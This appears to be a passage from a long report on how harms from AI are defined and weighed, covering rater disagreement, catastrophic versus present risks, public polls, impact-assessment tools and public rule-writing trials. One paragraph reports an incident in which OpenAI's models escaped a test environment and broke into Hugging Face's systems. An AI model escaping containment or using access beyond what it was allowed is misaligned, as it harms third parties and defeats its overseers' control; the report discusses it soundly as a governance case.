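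Individuals are also inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a PRISM participant who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They also found that when two PluriHarms prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases.

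Removing inconsistent raters can change which prompts are judged harmful. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who cleans the data this way will get a stricter model, and may not realise they have made that choice.

Experts sometimes disagree too consistently for the differences to be random. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts rated a chatbot's responses. One expert gave 170 responses a 4 for how well they kept to appropriate boundaries, and another gave 163 of those same responses a 2. Averaging the two ratings for those 163 responses would produce a 3, a score neither expert gave them.

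People may also agree about which harms are worse without agreeing on how bad they are. The four raters in *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, ranked the categories of harm almost identically, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. They could probably agree on which harms a framework should cover, but would then disagree about the severity threshold, much as Bell and Osman do.

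Harm ratings depend much more on what is being rated than on who is rating it. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) could explain about 27% of the variation in ratings from the content of the prompts, but only about 2% from the raters' demographic and psychological traits, or 7% when it allowed those traits to interact. Raters gave higher scores to prompts involving harm to children, self-harm and crime, and lower scores to those involving psychological or social harm. Severity scales also give more weight to tangible harms, so the people who write them may have similar priorities to the public.

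Most of this disagreement is between citizens of the same country, so a national definition of harm would leave most of it unresolved. Developers also can't yet save money by asking a language model to imitate each culture. Saakyan and colleagues tried this on three datasets. On the only one with ratings from all four groups of countries, the models did not consistently beat a program that labeled everything unsafe.

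### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Raters judge one output at a time, but governments and companies have to decide which kinds of harm deserve most of their attention. Some people want them to focus on catastrophes, such as humans losing control of AI, while others think this distracts from harms that are already happening.

Domino and Weedon made the second argument in September 2026, after leaders of the top AI companies had published new warnings. In their view, public discussion treats risk as located inside a model. Responsibility then falls to the companies and technical experts who can test the model, and the solutions are "mitigations" and "safeguards". People's rights, and what people can do after a system has harmed them, get less attention.

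One of their examples is an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. People had made several design decisions that contributed to the breach, and an OpenAI team had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May, but news reports described a "rogue" or out-of-control AI. The independent investigators described such design decisions but treated OpenAI's governance as outside their remit. The incident supports Domino and Weedon's point about responsibility. It also fits both kinds of harm, because it was a present harm to Hugging Face and a warning about future systems.

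Other harms get far less publicity. In *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*, Werdmuller (2026) quotes a Rest of World report on machine translation into Tigrinya, which about 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. The software translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". In the same report, Elizabeth Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa says that big companies focus on dangers such as deception and bioweapons, and pay little attention to language failures or whether affected people can get a remedy.

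The case for putting catastrophic risk first starts from the idea that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. *Big bang, low bar* makes this argument in reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The cut-off formula for the benefits scheme gives the same result. If ignoring a real threat is 999 times as bad as preparing for one that never comes, we should prepare whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 999), or one in a thousand. In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

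Extinction is also irreversible. HMRC could repay claimants whose benefits it had wrongly suspended and change its procedure, but nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone. If precautions take years to develop, waiting for clear evidence may mean starting too late.

This is a strong argument against ignoring catastrophic risk, but a weaker one for putting that risk first. Its priority also depends on whether a particular precaution would work and what else the money could do. A patient who reads about intravenous insecticides, for example, needs a correction now. Nobody can check a 5% estimate against past cases, and a formula can justify almost any precaution if the loss in it is large enough.

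Part of the dispute is about psychology and can be tested. If frightening stories about the future distract people, those who read them should become less concerned about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

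The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five news headlines and opening passages about AI threatening humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. The control group read nothing. Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do. In the third experiment, they rated whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years and how significant it would be.

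| Effect of the existential headlines, compared with no headlines | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's perceived ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| AI's perceived ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Perceived impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (second), just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

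The correction is necessary because some differences will look significant by chance when many hypotheses are tested, and Hoes and Gilardi tested 69. The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for distraction, but it did not reappear in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been due to chance. In every group in that experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

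They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising because one includes the end of humanity. They may have thought of the existential outcomes as less than total, or the scale may have limited the difference in ratings, since someone who gives widespread job losses an 8 can give extinction only 2 points more.

The experiments show fairly convincingly that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people care noticeably less about present harms straight afterwards. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and says the result refutes the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate harm. Hoes is more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

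Domino and Weedon's argument is mostly about institutions, which the experiments did not study. A person can worry about two problems at once, but a regulator with 20 inspectors has to split its staff between them. To test whether the warnings distract institutions, researchers would have to follow budgets, staff, parliamentary time and news coverage over several years, and work out what would have happened without the warnings.

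Campaigners may have practical reasons to talk about present harms, whatever they think about future ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on the public and report that those about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more than those about extinction. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, so they have an interest in finding messages that mobilise people.

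### Which harms the public ranks highest

Job loss is near the top of most lists of people's concerns about AI. In a poll covering many countries, people most often mentioned losing jobs, humans losing control of advanced AI, and misuse by bad actors (GZERO Media, *AI becomes a top global concern*, 2026). A Gallup International survey of over 60,000 people in 61 countries, conducted from October 2025 to January 2026, found that 36% worried that AI could replace their jobs (The Express Tribune, *AI job fears vary across regions*).

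The ranking of concerns depends on who answers. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, an AI system interviewed 80,508 users of the company's chatbot, Claude, in 159 countries. Their top concern was that AI makes things up, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern*. We would expect this from people who depend on a chatbot's answers every day. The interviews are weaker evidence about harms to people who don't use a chatbot, such as claimants whom a model scores without their knowledge.

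People in poorer countries tend to be more hopeful about AI. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* describes Ipsos polling in which respondents in every country with a GDP per head below $36,000 expected more benefits than drawbacks. People in richer countries were generally more cautious, except in Singapore. In the poll that GZERO Media covered, respondents in the United States and Canada were the most negative, while those in Nigeria were the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

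But people who expect AI to make their country richer can still think it very dangerous. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports that 40% of Gen Z adults in India call the dangers of AI "very serious", the same share as in the United States. The figure was 39% in both Indonesia and South Africa, and 13% in China. Governments should therefore not treat optimism about AI as a sign that people want less protection.

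Differences in how familiar people are with AI make these comparisons harder still. In a 25-country survey, the Pew Research Center found that about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. A Kenyan who has heard little about AI may rank its harms differently after a bank uses a model to deny her a loan.

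Most of these polls also ask about AI in general or about broad categories such as jobs. Someone whose benefits were wrongly stopped because of a fraud score might choose "misuse", "loss of control" or nothing, and the ranking would not show what had happened to them.

### From what people prefer to what a rule should protect

Suppose a perfect survey found that 70% of the invented city's residents prefer Bell's cut-off of 80. To conclude that 80 is right, the council would also need a value judgement, such as "the city should do what most residents want". Osman could reply that most residents will never receive a suspension letter, and that they should not decide how much hardship a minority must bear for the majority's benefit.

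Missing information can also shape preferences. Shah, for example, cannot want a supplement she has never heard of. Some participants in PluriHarms changed their ratings when a researcher reworded the question, and it is unclear which answer a framework should follow in such cases.

A more serious example from the harm ratings is a message congratulating Uganda on "fighting back against violent homosexuality", which Saakyan and colleagues classed as culturally sensitive. Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it harmful, compared with one of five from secular countries that put more weight on survival. Five raters are too few to represent those countries. But even if most people there saw no harm in the message, it could still endanger gay people, who may need protection most where the majority holds that view. A developer who tried to respect local values by setting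 each country's rules by its average rating would remove that protection.

What people say should still count for a lot. Claimants know things about missed rent that no official does, and a city that ignored them would probably define hardship badly. Some things are also harmful largely because of how people react to them. For *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries about how AI should depict their cultures. When asked to choose the three kinds of identity most important to their culture, 48% included religion or tradition, more than chose any other kind. Some respondents wanted AI never to represent certain aspects of their culture, and religion and tradition were prominent among these. If members of a community find an image of a sacred figure deeply offensive, an outsider can hardly tell them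 they are mistaken about being offended.

Even then, the council or company has to decide whether the offence justifies a ban. A reformer within the same religion might want to make the image because the majority objects to it. In India and Nigeria, the researchers ran the survey only in English, so many of the believers the rule would affect could not have answered it. Asking people to write or rank the rules would let them consider conflicts like the one between the reformer and the majority, which a questionnaire about their preferences rarely does.

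## Question sets and impact assessments that bring assumptions to light

Survey designers can only ask about assumptions they have already noticed. Alexandrova's three rules begin with uncovering the value assumptions in a study, but people who share an assumption may not recognise it as one. HMRC's staff knew their work well and still treated the payroll check as a staffing matter. Several methods are meant to help people notice such assumptions by giving them a fixed set of questions to answer before they act.

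### Ulrich's twelve questions

The social scientist Werner Ulrich developed critical systems heuristics in the 1980s to examine boundary judgements. Ulrich's *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* groups the method's twelve questions under motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. People answer each question twice, first saying how things are and then how they ought to be. A gap between the two answers often points to a judgement that nobody has discussed.

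The first nine questions concern the people involved in a scheme. The last three concern people who are affected by the scheme but not involved in it (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2020, *Critical Systems Heuristics*). Suppose the invented city has adopted Bell's draft, and Osman works through all twelve questions.

| Question | Is (Bell's scheme) | Ought (Osman's view) | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
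| **Motivation** | | | |
| 1. Whose interests does it serve? | Taxpayers and claimants who share the budget | Everyone entitled to support, and their children | People whose payments stop are not among those it serves |
| 2. What is its purpose? | To reduce losses from fraud | To pay the right amount on time | Failing to pay an honest person is not an error |
| 3. What counts as success? | Pounds saved | Few honest people suspended, and fast repayment | Claimants' time and worry cost nothing |
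| **Power** | | | |
| 4. Who decides? | The head of the benefits department | The elected council, advised by claimants | The cut-off is a technical setting |
| 5. What does the decision-maker control? | The model, the payments and the staff | Also an emergency hardship fund | Claimants can live without the money for a while |
| 6. What is outside the decision-maker's control? | The total budget and benefits law | Also the outcome of appeals | The department can judge its own mistakes fairly |
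| **Knowledge** | | | |
| 7. Who counts as an expert? | Data analysts and fraud investigators | Also debt advisers and claimants | People who have missed the rent have opinions, not expertise |
| 8. What counts as relevant knowledge? | Payment records and old fraud cases | Also what happens to households after a suspension | The labels on the old cases are correct |
| 9. What guarantees that it will work? | The model's accuracy on old cases | A trial without suspensions, checked by an outside auditor | New claimants will resemble old ones |
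| **Legitimacy** | | | |
| 10. Who speaks for people affected but not involved? | Nobody | A claimants' group, and someone for their children | People who don't complain have not suffered |
| 11. How can they free themselves from the scheme's view of them? | They can appeal against their own suspension | They can also challenge the cut-off | The rule itself is not open to dispute |
| 12. Which worldview prevails? | A fraud score is a screening test | The council also hears the view that it is a penalty | Losing income for a month is not a punishment |

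Osman's answers are no more neutral than Bell's. Bell could write in the "ought" column that the head of department should decide, because fraudsters adapt faster than a council can meet. Ulrich accepts this and says that no method can identify the right boundaries. The questions can still help Bell and Osman see what they disagree about. Bell says the scheme works because it saves money, and Osman says it fails because most of the people it suspends are honest. Both statements are true, but they don't settle the dispute because Bell and Osman measure success differently, as question 3 makes clear.

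The answers also depend on one another. If the scheme should serve claimants' children too, success cannot be measured only in pounds saved, and fraud investigators cannot be the only experts.

But the questions cannot supply knowledge that the people answering them lack. HMRC's staff could have answered question 8 with "flight records and benefit claims" without thinking of the Irish land border.

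The wording of the questions can be another obstacle. In a comment on Ulrich's article, a former student said that the people she interviewed liked the ideas but found the questions wordy and hard to use. Ulrich replied that short versions are enough for most people once they understand the intent, and that schools should teach everyone to ask such questions.

*Critical Systems Heuristics* (Hutcheson, Morton and Blair, 2023), which shares its title with Ulrich and Reynolds's chapter, is a review of 77 papers on the method. Their subjects range from Indonesian beef farming to Australian water management, and some of the papers are purely theoretical. Only 12 are self-described action research, in which researchers work with participants to improve a situation.

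Two projects reportedly had practical effects. A study of quality assurance in South African universities influenced the policy's final design. In Colombia, researchers used the questions to help design a school anti-violence programme that has affected more than a million people. They combined the questions with other methods, so we cannot tell how much the questions contributed. The review's list of subjects includes technology but not AI regulation. Osman's table therefore illustrates what the questions could expose in an AI scheme, but is not evidence that they would change it.

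Unequal power also limits the method. Hutcheson and colleagues describe Gerald Midgley's objection that the questions require a debate, which powerful people can refuse to have. If the head of the benefits department will not meet claimants, the twelve questions may help claimants write a better complaint, but claimants will also need to campaign.

### From a value to a design requirement

Value-sensitive design, an approach associated with Batya Friedman, asks designers to consider human values throughout their work. One technique is to work down from a value, which says what matters, to a norm, which says what someone must do for its sake, and then to design requirements, which a developer can build and a manager can check. One chain for the city might be:

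- **Value:** People who live on a benefit should be able to rely on it.
- **Norm:** The city must not stop a payment until the claimant has had a fair chance to prove entitlement.
- **Design requirements:** The software cannot suspend anyone by itself. A score above the cut-off triggers a letter, and payments continue for 30 days after the city sends it. The letter names the documents required, and claimants can provide them online, by post or at the counter.

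Each line in the chain gives a way to achieve the line above it and a reason for the line below it. The steps are not logical deductions, so Bell could accept the value and choose a different norm, such as "the city must correct a wrongful suspension within two days", which would require a fast appeals team instead of 30 days' notice. Both designs protect honest claimants, but if the post is late or the appeals team is ill, Bell's leaves the claimant without money, while Osman's costs the city money. Someone also has to decide whether 30 days is a fair chance, since a claimant waiting for a foreign birth certificate may need 60.

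A written chain is most useful when someone later wants to change a requirement. If HMRC's payroll check had included the note "so that we don't suspend people who evidently still work in Britain", the staff who moved it would have known they were giving up that protection.

*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) breaks values down in a similar way. It divides each value into criteria and lists how someone could recognise each criterion in a real system, for example from a measurement, a working practice or a visible cue to users. It also arranges the values in a circle, where neighbours, such as privacy and security, share an aim, and values on opposite sides, such as privacy and explainability, tend to conflict. The city would face that conflict if it could not explain a claimant's high score without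 revealing what her former partner had told an investigator.

Yurrita and colleagues want people other than developers to help settle such conflicts, partly because technical staff often struggle to recognise an ethical issue. They illustrate the steps with an application for life insurance, but the example cannot show whether an insurer that used the method would make different decisions.

### A procedure for conflicts between values

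When two values conflict, an official needs some way to choose. In *AI in Public Decision-Making*, de Fine Licht and Folland (2025) propose five steps for public administrators:

1. Measure harms and benefits, using questionnaires about people's moods, satisfaction with life and sense of purpose. These roughly match the hedonist, desire-based and objective-list views of a good life.
2. Weigh them. Officials score each effect from 1 to 5 on its severity, on whether it was inevitable and on whether it would have happened anyway. Harms then count 1.5 times as much as benefits of the same size.
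3. Check the system against standards such as accuracy, fairness, legality and explainability.
4. Eliminate options that are clearly worse than others.
5. If people still disagree about fundamental values, bring those affected together to deliberate and then vote. The agency must publish its reasons and allow appeals.

The fourth step uses three tests from decision theory. De Fine Licht and Folland imagine a city choosing how to allocate public housing. It could keep its first-come, first-served queue, adopt a points system, use a simple model based on data that applicants agreed to share, or use a complex model that also uses their social media.

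The first test, dominance, removes the queue because an alternative is both more accurate and more equal between groups. The second test, supervaluationism, removes any option that fails on every reasonable reading of a vague standard. It removes the complex model, which fails however the city interprets its rule against using data without consent. The third test, maximality, keeps every option that is not definitely worse than another. The simple model is more accurate and the points system is more equal, so both remain and the city moves on to deliberation.

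The weight of 1.5 on harm is a value judgement. De Fine Licht and Folland adjusted it until it gave consistent results across established philosophical examples, and they advise agencies to refine it. Its effect on the benefits scheme depends on whether officials count stopping fraud as a benefit or as preventing a harm. Bell's cut-off of 80 makes sense only if a missed fraud is at least 2.5 times as bad as a wrongful suspension. If stopping a fraud is a benefit, the extra weight on harm raises that minimum to 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75. Bell would object that fraud harms everyone who shares the budget, so stopping it prevents a harm and the minimum should stay at 2.5.

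People also disagree about whether to give less weight to harms that would have happened anyway. Reid's payment would have failed even without the suspension, so the suspension would get little weight, although Osman thinks the city wronged him.

De Fine Licht and Folland apply the procedure to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. They assign hypothetical scores, including 5 out of 5 for severity, and conclude that the harms outweighed modest efficiency gains. This is an easy test because anyone scoring the scheme today knows how it ended. De Fine Licht and Folland acknowledge that the example does not validate the procedure, and they recommend pilot studies in public agencies and checks on whether different officials give the same scores. The procedure is still untested, and a small agency may not have the staff to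 carry out all five steps.

De Fine Licht's *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (2025) illustrates a related eight-step version with a neural network that the Swedish Public Employment Service uses to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. The prediction affects the support they get. The network was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for a simpler model that is easier to explain, a difference of about 2,000 correct predictions in 100,000 assessments. But Swedish authorities must justify their decisions to the people concerned, which is harder when nobody can follow how the model reached its prediction.

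Quantifying the conflict between accuracy and transparency makes it easier to discuss. A manager has little basis for choosing between the two in general, but can reasonably ask whether 2,000 better predictions are worth 100,000 weaker explanations. De Fine Licht analysed a system the agency had already introduced, so the case does not show whether officials who followed the steps would have chosen the simpler model.

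### Value profiles written by communities

Under de Fine Licht's procedures, the agency stays in charge. Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, would instead let communities write down their own values for AI systems to follow, in machine-readable lists called value profiles, which include rights and duties. Members maintain a profile together, and a group that disagrees can copy it and change it, as programmers do with open-source software. Each user chooses which profiles apply in which situations. For example, a profile from a fair-trading group could forbid an AI system from designing a website where cancelling a subscription takes more steps than signing up. Rules based on human rights and existing law limit what any profile can contain.

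Letting people choose a profile suits a chatbot better than a fraud model. Shah could choose one for the adviser that explains her benefits, but the city cannot let claimants choose how it scores them, because fraudsters would choose the most lenient profile. Mayer suggests that public bodies instead publish their own priorities as a profile. A police department, for example, might give violent crime a weight of 10 and minor offences a weight of 1. The city might give missed fraud a weight of 4 and wrongful suspension a weight of 1. That would state Bell's assumption clearly, but the city would have written the profile, and a claimant who disagreed could not switch it off.

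Mayer also acknowledges that communities could become isolated from one another, large ones could dominate small ones, and users could find the settings overwhelming. The paper presents the idea as a research programme and reports no trial of it.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an impact assessment before they automate decisions about clients. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version. The questions carry different weights (Government of Canada, 2025), and the total score assigns the system to one of four impact levels.

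The level determines the safeguards. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Departments must also publish the assessment before they launch a system. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage a backlog of claims lists a score of 30 points. That score put the tool at level 1, so the department did not need a peer review or a public notice.

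A score like this can hide a dispute about values. Suppose the invented city copies the idea and requires an independent review for any system that scores more than 40. The fraud model gets 30 points from the other questions. The last question asks how reversible the effects are, from 1 (easily) to 4 (not at all), and the city multiplies the answer by a weight. Bell answers 1, because the city repays wrongly suspended claimants. Osman answers 4, because the city cannot undo an eviction.

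| Weight of the question | Total with Bell's answer | Total with Osman's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35, no review | 50, review |
| 2 | 32, no review | 38, no review |

If the question has a weight of 5, the review depends on whether Osman takes "effects" to mean the payment or what happens to the claimant without it. Osman's answer makes no difference if the weight is 2, because whoever designed the questionnaire has already decided the matter by choosing that weight.

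The choice of questions also matters. An early version of the Canadian tool asked whether a project was subject to extensive public scrutiny or frequent litigation, as Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) report in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. By that measure, a system that harms people who can't afford lawyers looks safer than one that harms people who can. Metcalf and colleagues consider a scored list of yes-or-no answers a shallow form of accountability, because a department can complete it without explaining how its system works. The Canadian team has changed the questions and scoring over time and calls the tool a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

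Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the completed impact assessment for a Canadian visa system with applicants' experiences. Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications by complexity and approve some people's eligibility automatically, but officers make every refusal. The department rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long answer, which left little room to describe the people affected. The department reported consulting academics, immigration lawyers and the Privacy Commissioner's office, among others. Das and colleagues do not mention any applicants among those consulted.

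They also collected over 3,200 posts from Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, about 5% of which concerned visitor visas. People compared waiting times and guessed at the reasons for refusals. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November and worried that another refusal would harm their chances later. Another person said the department had refused a friend a visa for a four-hour stopover because of insufficient funds. The assessment did not properly capture how waiting and uncertainty affect families.

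The posts are not a representative sample, and they don't show that the model caused any particular delay or refusal. The department could fairly answer that it was assessing the model, and that people waited for visas before the model existed. That answer is a boundary judgement, since the model affects which applications move quickly. Das and colleagues examined only one assessment, so finding out how often departments consult affected people would require checking who took part in every published assessment.

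### The fundamental rights assessment in Article 27

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a different kind of assessment, without a score. It applies to public bodies, to companies that provide public services, and to organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before they first use most kinds of high-risk system, they must describe:

- how they will use it, and for how long and how often
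- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how humans will oversee it
- what they will do if harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints

They must then send the results to the national authority that supervises the market, using a template from the AI Office.

Unlike Bell's draft, these categories prompt the invented city to think about claimants. But the city decides who belongs on the list. If it lists only "benefit claimants", it will not have to consider their children or landlords. Article 27 also doesn't say how serious a risk must be before the city should abandon the system, and it doesn't require the authority to approve the assessment. A recital suggests involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but the article does not require this.

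The EU postponed Article 27 along with other high-risk rules, so the city would not need to complete an assessment until December 2027. Until then, there will be little evidence of how public bodies answer these questions when the law requires them to.

### How harms become "impacts"

An assessment can look thorough and still leave out the worst of what happened. Metcalf and colleagues explain this by distinguishing harms, which people experience, from impacts, which assessors define so that they can measure and compare them. An environmental assessment, for example, measures pollutants in a river as a stand-in for the illness they may cause. Assessors construct the impact by choosing what to measure, and that measure may represent the harm well or badly.

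The city could similarly define its impact as "suspensions lasting more than 14 days". This is easy to count, but a claimant whose rent is due on day 3 could lose her home without appearing in the figures. Staff could also improve the figures by restoring every payment on day 14, which would do nothing for people in more urgent need. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, by Watkins, Moss and colleagues, calls defining an impact an ethical choice because it puts some communities' concerns ahead of others'.

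The main example in Metcalf and colleagues' paper is Facebook's human rights assessment for Myanmar. In 2018 the company hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to study its role in the conflict there. About 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh, and critics accused Facebook of playing a key part by letting hatred spread. The consultants followed the standard method and listed effects on rights such as security and privacy. One listed effect on security was that accounts used to incite violence "may not be identified and removed". The report did not mention the refugee crisis, and it mentioned genocide twice, both times in connection with something helpful that Facebook had done or could do.

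Measurement is still useful. An authority that has to compare 200 systems needs some common categories, and a bad measure is easier to criticise than no measure. Metcalf and colleagues want the impacts that assessors measure to reflect people's actual harms as closely as possible, which requires the people who suffer those harms to help define what is counted.

### Paperwork and changed decisions

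Critics say that such exercises mostly produce documents. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, warn that companies that manage risk themselves can create "symbolic or ceremonial structures" that make the companies look legitimate but do little for the public. In Metcalf and colleagues' account of how this happens, a company that assesses itself also decides what the rules mean, and may eventually treat the assessment as a box to tick. HMRC's assessment, which predicted a small burden, fits this criticism.

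But some assessments and outside reviews have been followed by changes. Facebook removed accounts belonging to Myanmar's military leaders, including its commander-in-chief, after the assessment and intense public pressure, though the removals came too late for the refugees. It is unclear how much the assessment contributed to that decision.

The evidence is better for Gender Shades, which found that commercial facial analysis systems made the most errors on darker-skinned women. A year later, the systems it named were significantly less biased than similar systems it had not named. Gender Shades was an audit rather than an impact assessment, and outsiders did it without the companies' permission and published the results. The improvement suggests that publicity can lead companies to improve their systems even when nobody has the power to order a change.

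A review of Canada's visa model by government scientists had a more modest effect. The scientists recommended trying more complex methods, but the immigration department kept its simpler model because it was easier to explain. The review still made the department state a preference for explainability that it might otherwise have left unstated.

For Metcalf and colleagues, the most important condition is a body that can judge the assessment and order changes. Under American environmental law, for example, agencies can require a developer to alter a project. According to *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), such a body for algorithms should require serious consultation with the people a system might affect, make developers fix the harms they can fix, and publish parts of the assessment. HMRC's assessment met none of these conditions when it could have mattered most.

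Meeting these conditions takes time. A six-month review of the city's model would delay fraud detection by six months, and Bell could reasonably say that a city with 50 minor systems cannot review them all. The usual solution is to reserve the full process for systems with high scores. But the department that wants the system calculates the score, and its staff may answer "easily reversible" in good faith because they have never met anyone who lost a home. If claimants could see and dispute that answer before the launch, the city could limit the number of reviews without letting the department alone decide which systems get one.

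## Trials in which the public writes or ranks the rules

A claimant who disputes an answer in an impact assessment still has no say over which questions the assessment contains. Since late 2022, AI companies and universities have run trials in which members of the public help write or rank the rules.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude partly with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tested whether the public could write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the test. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. They had to vote on 30 statements before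 they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, and gave each statement s a "group-aware consensus" score:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 95% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. If group A contains two thirds of the participants, about 83% of all participants agree, but the statement fails because its score is below the effective threshold of 0.723. A smaller opinion group can therefore sometimes block what a larger one wants.

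The researchers set the threshold to make the public constitution similar in length to Anthropic's own, because they wanted the training to work. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. They did not base the threshold on how much agreement makes a rule legitimate.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version emphasized objectivity and adapting to people with disabilities more. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well in mathematics and language, but the one with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained why it was not, while the other refused to answer.

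The comparison shows that the public's constitution changed the model's behaviour, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, so they could not establish that the model behaved as participants wanted.

Participants also had no say over whether Anthropic would use their constitution in its products. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote Claude's constitution in January 2026, moving away from a simple list of principles. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique in the *California Law Review*, sums up the new document's position on who decides as "Anthropic decides".

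### Rules from eight focus groups

Researchers at Google DeepMind heard from far fewer people in more depth. Between December 2022 and March 2023, they held eight online focus groups and paid the 44 participants $150 each (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024, *STELA*). There were two groups each for women, Latino people, African American people and Southeast Asian people.

The participants discussed sample conversations with a chatbot. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that after five years in the industry the engineer is "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it could not tell.

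Two researchers turned the comments into 38 rules. For example, a remark that one answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental. The researchers kept a possible rule even if only one of them had noticed it. A concern that came up in one community could therefore survive without majority support, as the Latino participants' objection to the term "illegal aliens" did.

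Bergman and colleagues then compared the 38 rules with those that developers had written for three models. Rules about impartiality made up about 21% of the focus groups' set, but the sets for Claude and Meta's Llama 2 had none. Rules about avoiding harm made up 11% of it, compared with 31% for Claude and 73% for Llama 2. Human rights did not come up, but the researchers had chosen conversations about offensive or insensitive speech, which gave participants little reason to mention, say, a right to education.

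Bergman and colleagues say the process was not fully participatory because participants did not propose rules themselves. Experts checked that the rules matched the comments. The researchers left the question of how to use the rules in training a model for later work.

### OpenAI's worldwide survey

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

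OpenAI tested whether people agreed with the Spec by having one of its models use it to rank the same answers. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement between people and one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced its rankings. The model may therefore have agreed with people even where the Spec's wording could support a different answer equally well.

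OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly using automated tools. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They weighed risks that participants had not considered, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

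In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and care for the people affected, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI says that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users give instructions, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. That overstates what happened in 2025, when participants gave opinions and the company's staff made every decision.

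### Public spaces in Montréal

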